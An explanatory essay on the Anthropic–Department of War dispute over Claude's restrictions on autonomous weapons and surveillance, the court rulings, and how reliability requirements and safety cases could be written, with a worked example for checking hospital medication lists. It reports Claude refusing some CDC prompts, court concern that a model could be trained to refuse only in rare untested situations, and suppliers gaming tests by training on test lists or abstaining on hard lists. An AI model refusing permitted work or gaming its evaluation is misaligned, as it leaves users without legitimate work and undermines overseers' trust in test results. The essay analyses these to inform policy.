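US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The terms for the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

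Anthropic's main objection to the surveillance use was that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, while its main concern about weapons was reliability. In a statement on 26 February, it accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but said that today's frontier systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. It had offered to work with the department on improving reliability, and said the department had not accepted the offer.

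Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons concerned oversight as well as reliability. Fortune (2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that without proper oversight, such systems could not be relied on for the "critical judgment" of professional troops. Better accuracy alone might therefore not have satisfied the company.

Hegseth had met Amodei two days before the statement. According to the court's order, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 27 February to accept. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

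Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

### What the courts decided

The department relied on two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the law in her case concerns covert sabotage by an adversary, not an open disagreement over contract terms. She accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

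On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security tasks. The judges held that this law does not require a bad motive, and they did not doubt the company's "noble intentions". The department can therefore remove Claude from its systems and prohibit contractors from using it in defence work. The ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government.

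On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the court had not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably grant a rehearing.

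### Who should decide how the military uses a model

The department has a good case that military leaders, who answer to an elected government, should decide how the military uses what it buys, rather than a supplier like Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued on CNBC that most of the department's suppliers develop weapons, so a product they cannot use for that work is a risk to the supply chain. In the interview, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said that Anthropic's terms excluded weapons development and battlefield management. Those exclusions are broader than the two restrictions that, according to the court's order, Anthropic refused to drop.

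A restriction can also make a system less dependable in an emergency. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had proposed the department call it in real time to request exceptions, which would be hard to rely on in combat. According to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026), the Justice Department argued that the restrictions could create uncertainty about permitted uses and risk disabling military systems during operations. Even if Anthropic had accepted the "all lawful uses" clause, the tests and approvals in Directive 3000.09 would still have applied before Claude could be put in a weapon.

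But a use can be lawful even if a system is not reliable enough for it, and the directive requires both a legal review and performance tests. Anthropic argued that it understood how its models fail. In an email to the department, Amodei wrote that the company's proposals came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The directive offered Anthropic limited reassurance, because it is the department's own policy and allows waivers. If Anthropic had accepted the clause, it could not have used the contract to object to a weapon it considered unsafe.

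Neither Anthropic nor the department could calculate Claude's failure rate alone. The sum that defines the probability of failure combines O(x), the requests on which Claude fails, with P(x), how often each request would occur. Anthropic knew more about O(x) but could not see the department's prompts. The department knew more about P(x) because it was far more familiar with likely targets, sensors and enemy tactics.

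The department's response also matters for other suppliers. M-25-21 encourages agencies to document the known limitations of the AI they buy, but suppliers have a reason not to disclose limitations if doing so can lose them defence business. The public designation created more of this pressure than choosing another vendor would have. A defence bill before Congress in July would have prevented such designations of US companies for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

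### The evidence on reliability

Judge Lin's order gives no failure rate from either side. Anthropic based its view on its training and testing of Claude, but the order describes no results for any weapon task. General tests give some support for caution. In Google DeepMind's exam of elementary questions, for example, most of the models' wrong answers came from errors of visual perception. This is weak evidence about a weapon that has its own target-recognition software and might use a language model only to plan its route.

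The department worried about a different kind of failure, in which Claude refuses an order or stops working. A memo by Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during an operation, but the government later dropped this claim. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access or change a model once the department has deployed it, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new model before deployment.

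The remaining concern was that Anthropic might train a future version to refuse certain tasks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals court cited earlier refusals, although Anthropic had since resolved them. Judge Lin described a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. The incident shows that refusals can disrupt government work, but not how often the military version would refuse a lawful order.

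### A test that could have settled the factual part

The two sides could have measured both wrongful attacks and refusals in one trial, for example by testing a drone that searches a marked area for missile launchers and attacks them without asking a human for approval. The department would choose a realistic mix of terrain, weather, civilian traffic and decoys. Both sides would agree beforehand to count an attack on anything except a launcher as a serious failure, and to count refusals to attack a launcher separately. On a test range or in a simulator, the testers know what each object is, so the results would be easier to grade than medical advice.

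If the drone correctly ignored 2,995 objects that were not launchers, its rate of wrongful attack would be below 0.1% per object at 95% confidence. Even that rate might be too high, because a drone that passes 200 civilian vehicles on a mission could still have up to an 18% chance of attacking at least one of them.

Human crews could judge the same cases. If the crews wrongly attacked 20 of 1,000 objects and the drone wrongly attacked 5, the crews' true rate would be above about 1.3% and the drone's below about 1.1%, each at 95% confidence. That would be good evidence against Anthropic's claim, at least for this job. The opposite result would support it.

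An opposing team should then have time to study the drone and design new decoys before a second round. If the drone did much worse in that round, the first score would be a poor guide to its performance in war. The department's director of operational test and evaluation could oversee the trial, since that office already evaluates weapons tests. Anthropic's engineers could help set up the model, so neither side could blame a bad result on poor setup.

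The contract could have let Anthropic prohibit Claude's use in this kind of weapon until a named version passed the test, and then lifted the prohibition for that version and that job. This would not have resolved the disagreement over surveillance, where accuracy was not the main issue.

The trial would not fully answer the appeals court's concern either, because a supplier could in theory train a model to refuse only in some rare situation that the testers never tried. A trial also could not determine what rate of wrongful attacks is acceptable. The government has a better claim than a supplier to decide that, within the law, but a supplier that disagrees should still be free not to sell.

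## What the cases share, and how a requirement could be written

The drone trial would settle nothing unless both sides agreed beforehand on the job, the mix of cases, what counts as a failure and the pass mark. The table shows how far five technical methods and four sets of rules specify these, and how each deals with changes to the model.

| Case | What it predicts or detects | Tasks | Evidence | Threshold | Who checks | When the model changes |
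|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-question tests | Errors on tasks people find easy | Short questions with known answers | A 2024 study of three model families; a 544-prompt exam in 2026 | None | Researchers | Rerun the test |
| Princeton agent tests | Inconsistent, fragile or harmful behaviour | Web research, simulated airline service | 15 models, five runs per task | Left to each field | Researchers | Rerun the tests |
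| ADeLe | Success on one task, before the attempt | Benchmark questions | AUROC of 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.75 on new benchmarks | Deployer's choice | Researchers | Retrain the assessor |
| Deployment Simulation | Rate of misbehaviour after release | ChatGPT conversations, internal coding | Median forecast wrong by a factor of 1.5 | None | OpenAI | Run a new simulation |
| Semantic entropy and other detectors | A wrong answer, before anyone uses it | Mostly short factual questions | AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy at first, often lower since | Deployer's choice | Deployer | Reset the threshold on new errors |
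| Nuclear and aviation rules | Dangerous failures | Reactor shutdown, flight controls | Development process, tests, backups | As low as one failure in a billion flight hours | Outside regulator | Retest the changed software |
| EU AI Act | Inaccuracy and risk in high-risk uses | Eight listed areas, regulated products | Provider's tests and monitoring | "Appropriate" | Mostly the provider | New assessment if the change is substantial |
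| Utah's trials | Wrong prescriptions | Renewals, acne treatment | Doctors' reviews of real requests | 95% to 99% agreement in later agreements | Doctors and the state | No set test in the original agreement |
| US federal rules | Failures in high-impact uses and weapons | Benefits, diagnosis, targeting | Realistic tests before use | "Appropriate" or "acceptable" | The agency or department itself | New approval for substantial changes to weapons |

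Only the nuclear and aviation rules and Utah's agreements contain fixed numbers. Testing can't show that a system meets the strictest aviation limits, and Utah's reviews are affordable but too few to find rare errors. The EU and the US federal government avoid both problems by letting whoever sells or uses the system choose the number.

The technical methods produce measurements but don't set a pass mark. Several also do worse on unfamiliar work, so a hospital needs results on its own cases even if the supplier's figures are good.

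Testing a system before release can prevent harm, but the test cases may not resemble real ones. Evidence from actual use is more realistic, but it is available only after the system has affected people. The first phase of Utah's trial largely avoids this trade-off because the requests are real and a doctor checks each decision before it takes effect.

### How an assurance case works

Test results don't by themselves justify using a system. Engineers write an assurance case to explain why the results justify its use, and call it a safety case if the argument concerns safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the safety case's formal introduction to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965.

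Suppose a hospital claims that fewer than 1 in 200 of the medication lists its AI system approves contain a serious error. Its evidence is that pharmacists rechecked 600 approved lists and found no serious errors. Its argument is that those lists resemble the ones the system will approve next year, that the pharmacists would have noticed a serious error, and that the hospital will keep using the same version of the system.

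A defeater is a doubt that would break the argument if it were true. For example, all 600 lists might have come from weekdays, when senior doctors were on duty. The team keeps a log of defeaters and marks each one as open or resolved. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes such a log. One defeater in it is that two claims depend on the same test method, so a flaw in the method could undermine both. Another is that employees may change their behaviour unpredictably as they keep using an AI agent. This one remains open, and according to the log, more evidence could not resolve it. A case with an open defeater has not necessarily failed, and the log lets whoever approves the system see which doubts they are accepting.

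Assurance cases can also become what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", in which a case merely rubber-stamps a decision. They criticise a published case for an advanced AI system because it cites evidence for its claim that there is no risk of novel cyberattacks but gives no argument connecting the two. They also object to cases that cover only the finished model, because these show that the developer found no problems, not that it built the model safely.

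They cite Greenblatt, a critic from the AI alignment field, who thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. He has a point, since writing an argument produces no new evidence. But writing one could show the hospital what evidence to collect next, in this example a sample of weekend lists.

### Existing methods and general-purpose models

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, a six-stage method from the University of York. The developer defines the scope, sets measurable safety requirements, justifies the data, justifies the training, verifies the model on cases not used in development, and checks that it still works once installed. In the paper's example, a road-sign detector has to run on a lighter software library in the car than in development, so engineers repeat the verification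 on the car's hardware.

AMLAS is mainly for conventional machine learning, not large language models. A hospital that buys access to a language model usually can't justify the data or the training, which is also a problem under EASA's learning assurance. The hospital's safety case therefore depends more on AMLAS's other four stages and on monitoring.

Monitoring matters for conventional models too. When a prostate cancer tool assessed with AMLAS went into use, its users found a hazard its designers had not identified. The tool could detect cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue.

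UL 4600, a US standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, lists the topics that a safety case must address. Its latest edition added trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). UL says the standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety. It can therefore keep a company from overlooking a hazard, but a company could meet the standard and still accept too much risk.

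Attempts to write such cases for general-purpose models have so far mostly exposed gaps. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) wrote a safety argument for Talk2Drive, open-source software that uses a language model to turn a driver's spoken requests into commands for the car. They tried four models on 30 requests. With Gemini 3 Flash, one command took 105 seconds, and GPT-3.5 Turbo refused the request "Stop here please".

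The models agreed with a simple keyword rule on 57% to 70% of requests, but the rule was a poor standard because it assigned a lane change to "Please speed up". Thirty requests are too few to estimate a failure rate. Newer models may also respond faster. The researchers marked several parts of their argument as incomplete, including how a safety monitor would work, so a car maker can see what it would still have to build.

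*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable templates for safety cases, and *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) extends the safety case to the whole system around a model. Pan and colleagues propose a short "reliability case" with headings for the system's function, operating conditions, definition of failure, metrics, tests, monitoring and limits. A buyer could base a requirement on similar headings.

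### A requirement for checking discharge medication lists

Patients often leave hospital with mistakes in their medication lists. In *Effectiveness of pharmacist-led medication reconciliation on medication errors at hospital discharge*, 61.9% of patients in the control group had a clinically important error, compared with 9.3% of patients whose medicines a pharmacist had reconciled, or checked against their earlier records. Suppose a hospital that is short of pharmacists wants a general-purpose model to do this check and clear the lists that look right, so that pharmacists can concentrate on the rest.

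The dangerous mistake is to approve a medication list that contains an error. *Medication Discrepancies in Discharge Summaries and Associated Risk Factors for Elderly Patients* identifies a missing drug as the most common discrepancy, and a missing drug is easy to overlook because nothing on the page looks wrong. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026) found a similar weakness in language models. It tested them on comparing medication records, and they were more prone to miss drugs than to list wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and data format.

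The hospital also has to separate errors by the harm they could do. Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, defined 14 ways in which an AI-written discharge summary can fail, with five-point scales for frequency, severity and how easily someone would notice. They tried the method on only 36 summaries from four patients, but a hospital could use a similar exercise to define three classes:

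- Serious errors are those on a written list, such as a missing blood thinner, a tenfold dose of insulin or a drug to which the patient is allergic.
- Moderate errors are likely to require treatment or extra monitoring.
- Minor errors reach the patient but do no harm.

The requirement could then read as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

1. The system compares each draft list with the patient's earlier prescriptions, ward chart and discharge notes. It may clear the list, flag a problem or abstain, but it may not change the list. A pharmacist checks every list that the system does not clear, and a doctor signs every list.
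2. The approval covers adults leaving this hospital's general medical wards, except pregnant patients and those having chemotherapy. The hospital describes a year of past discharges by ward, day, language, number of drugs and missing records, and draws test cases in the same proportions.
3. At 95% confidence, fewer than 0.5% of cleared lists contain a serious error and fewer than 5% contain a moderate one. Minor errors have no limit, but the hospital reports them.
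4. Before approval, pharmacists check 600 randomly chosen cleared lists. The system passes if they find no serious errors and no more than 20 lists with moderate ones. The hospital then adds lists from patients on high-risk drugs until it has 299 from that group, also with no serious errors.
5. A separate detector examines every list that the model wants to clear. In a test on 100 wrongly cleared lists, it must catch at least 87. It may send no more than 10% of correctly cleared lists to a pharmacist.
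6. The system abstains if a record is missing or contradictory, the patient is outside the scope, two runs disagree, the detector raises an alarm or the check takes more than two minutes.
7. Two pharmacists with no ties to the supplier grade each test list from the full medical record, without seeing the system's answer. A third settles disagreements.
8. After approval, pharmacists recheck 100 randomly chosen cleared lists each month, within one working day of discharge. If the latest 600 include two serious errors, the system stops clearing lists.
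9. The approval lapses if anyone changes the model, its instructions, the detector, the record format or the drug reference, or adds a new group of patients. Pharmacists then check every list until the system passes again.

### What the numbers allow

The 600 lists in clause 4 come from the zero-failure bound. A hospital that cleared 10,000 lists a year at the 0.5% limit would still send 50 patients home with a serious error. Usual care may well be worse. A study cited in *Impact of electronic medication reconciliation interventions on medication discrepancies at hospital transitions* found 0.34 potentially serious discrepancies per patient under usual care and 0.27 with an electronic tool, though its definition of "potentially serious" may be broader than the hospital's written list of serious errors.

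Suppose 100 of 1,000 draft lists contain a serious error. The model flags 90 of these and would clear the other 10, along with 500 lists that have no serious error. It flags the remaining 400 for lesser problems. The detector then catches 8 of the 10 bad lists and sends 50 of the 500 good ones to a pharmacist. The system clears 452 lists, of which two (0.44%) contain a serious error, and pharmacists check 548 lists instead of 1,000.

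This system is within the limit, but it has only about a 7% chance of completing 600 lists without a serious error. To have a three in four chance of passing, it would need a true serious-error rate of about 1 in 2,000 lists. A hospital may still prefer rejecting acceptable systems to approving a bad one.

The monthly checks give a more precise estimate over time. A year without a serious error would put the rate below 0.25%. A service with a true rate of 0.5% would have about an 80% chance of triggering the stop rule within six months, compared with about 4% for a service with a true rate of 0.05% (1 in 2,000).

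The hospital must also record how many lists the system clears, because incident counts alone can mislead. Pan and colleagues show this with data on how often test cars in California left autonomous mode. Waymo's cars did so 224 times and Zoox's 58 times, but Waymo's rate per 1,000 miles was about a seventh of Zoox's.

### Which parts are possible today

A hospital could already define the scope, sample its discharges, run the 600-list test and carry out the monthly checks. Meeting these clauses requires staff time and access to records, but no new research.

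It is much less certain that the detector could meet its requirement. Catching 80% of wrong clearances while flagging 10% of right ones requires an AUROC of roughly 0.93, which is higher than semantic entropy or probes reached on errors that a model repeats. The detector would have to catch 87 of 100 wrong clearances in the test to show, at 95% confidence, that it catches at least 80%.

Finding 100 wrong clearances is easier, because the hospital can plant errors in correct lists. If the model misses a tenth of them, 1,000 planted errors produce 100 wrong clearances without further grading. The result would still only roughly indicate how the model handles real errors, which may be harder to spot.

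It is also unclear whether the main model would be good enough. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, pharmacists working with a language model caught 61% of prescribing errors in a test of 91 error scenarios. If the hospital's model caught only 61 of the 100 serious errors in the example above, about 1.7% of cleared lists would contain one, even with the same detector. Newer models may do better, but *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, published in September 2026, still describes language models as falling short of pharmacists' expertise.

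More knowledge of drugs may not make a medication-review system reliable. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested a system on the records of 277 patients. The system failed mainly by misjudging context, for example by applying a standard guideline without adjusting for the patient. A detector that only compared doses with a reference book would miss many such errors.

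Experts also disagree about severity. In *Impact of Partnered Pharmacist Medication Charting (PPMC) on Medication Discrepancies and Errors*, reviewers' severity ratings had a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The written list of serious errors reduces this disagreement but doesn't remove it for moderate errors.

Much stricter limits would take too long to verify. Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 cleared lists contain a serious error requires checking 2,995 lists and finding no such error. At 100 checks a month, that would take about two and a half years, and few suppliers are likely to keep a model unchanged for that long.

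### Who could enforce it

Such a requirement would fit into existing standards in England's National Health Service. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) discusses DCB0129, which applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160, which applies to organisations that use their products. Both involve a safety case and a hazard log. The hospital could put its test results in the safety case and its defeaters in the hazard log.

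The assessor's independence needs more protection than UL 4600 gives it. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that the independent assessor may be an employee of the company. Philip Koopman, who helped write the standard, encourages using outside assessors. He also said that when an assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". A hospital could require the supplier to publish the result of the assessment.

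Newer proposals put more weight on repeated checks. UL Solutions, a certification company, has written UL 3115, an outline for certifying AI-based products. The company emphasises continued monitoring and recertification, but it also sells these services and so has a commercial interest in frequent checks. Under NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework, described by Pan and colleagues, evaluators state their objectives, design tests for the setting, take measurements and then question the evidence. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for Britain's nuclear regulator, discusses how regulation could safely allow AI in nuclear operations.

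The hospital still has to test its own system. The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models before release but, according to Raconteur, does not assess how a model will affect a particular organisation.

### Gaming, cost and constant updates

Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers can improve a reliability score without fixing the underlying failures, and that a good score could be used to justify deploying a system too early. A supplier might train on the test lists or press the hospital to reclassify a serious error as moderate. Secret test cases, a written list of serious errors and random checks after approval make these tactics harder.

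A supplier could also pass by having the system abstain on all but the easiest lists. That would be safe but not very useful, so the contract should set a minimum share of lists that the system must clear.

Cost is a stronger objection. If two pharmacists each spend 20 minutes on a list, grading 600 lists takes 400 hours and costs €24,000 at €60 an hour. Ten small hospitals could contribute 60 lists each, but the combined result would be a poor guide to the error rate at a hospital whose patients or records differ from the rest. Even if that hospital's own 60 lists had no serious errors, they would only show that its rate of serious errors is below about 5%.

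A hospital that can't afford the test could still use the model as a second reader, with a pharmacist checking every list. The model would then save less time, but it might catch errors that the pharmacist missed. Earlier work cited in the September 2026 study found that people and a language model together detected more medication errors than either alone.

For many new services, nobody knows the operational profile at first. This hospital knows more, because past discharges show which patients and drugs to expect, but they don't show how doctors will behave once they know a system checks their lists. Some may become less careful, which would raise the share of bad lists. The hospital could therefore draw the 600 test lists from a trial period in which doctors see the system's results but pharmacists still check everything.

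Updates are the hardest problem. If the supplier replaces the model every two months and approval takes just as long, the hospital may never have an approved version. The contract could guarantee access to a fixed version for a year, though the hospital would then have to wait for improvements.

Retesting can also take less work than the original test. Pharmacists check every list that the system doesn't clear, so after the first test the hospital has graded answers for both cleared and uncleared lists. It can run a new version of the system on all of them and immediately see whether that version clears any list with a known error.

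This works only if the supplier has never seen the lists and can't keep trying until a version passes. A version with a true serious-error rate of 0.5% has about a 5% chance of passing one 600-list test. If the supplier submitted ten such versions with independent results, the chance of at least one passing would be about 40%. The hospital should therefore limit the number of attempts and keep adding fresh lists from its monthly checks. Zhao notes that software engineers have methods for carrying evidence from one version to the next, but to use them a hospital would need good reason to believe that the update had not introduced new errors.

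### Liability and insurance

Some would prefer to make companies pay for the harm they cause and let them decide how much to test. Regulators would then not have to guess the right error rate, and companies would have a reason to keep improving after passing a test.

But liability works only if someone notices the harm and can trace its cause. A patient who has a stroke three weeks after discharge may never learn that a blood thinner was missing from the list. If the patient finds out, the doctor who signed the list, the hospital, the company that built the checking system and the developer of the underlying model may blame one another. In its commentary on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the law firm Hogan Lovells expects uneven performance and autonomous agents to make it harder to allocate liability.

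Insurance would provide money to compensate patients, but the system would still need a test, because an insurer also has to estimate how often it fails. After 600 lists without a serious error, a hospital that clears 10,000 lists a year could still expect between almost none and 50 serious errors. If one in ten led to a €200,000 claim, the expected annual cost could be up to €1 million. An insurer would have good reason to demand the monthly checks and to charge less as the results narrowed that range.
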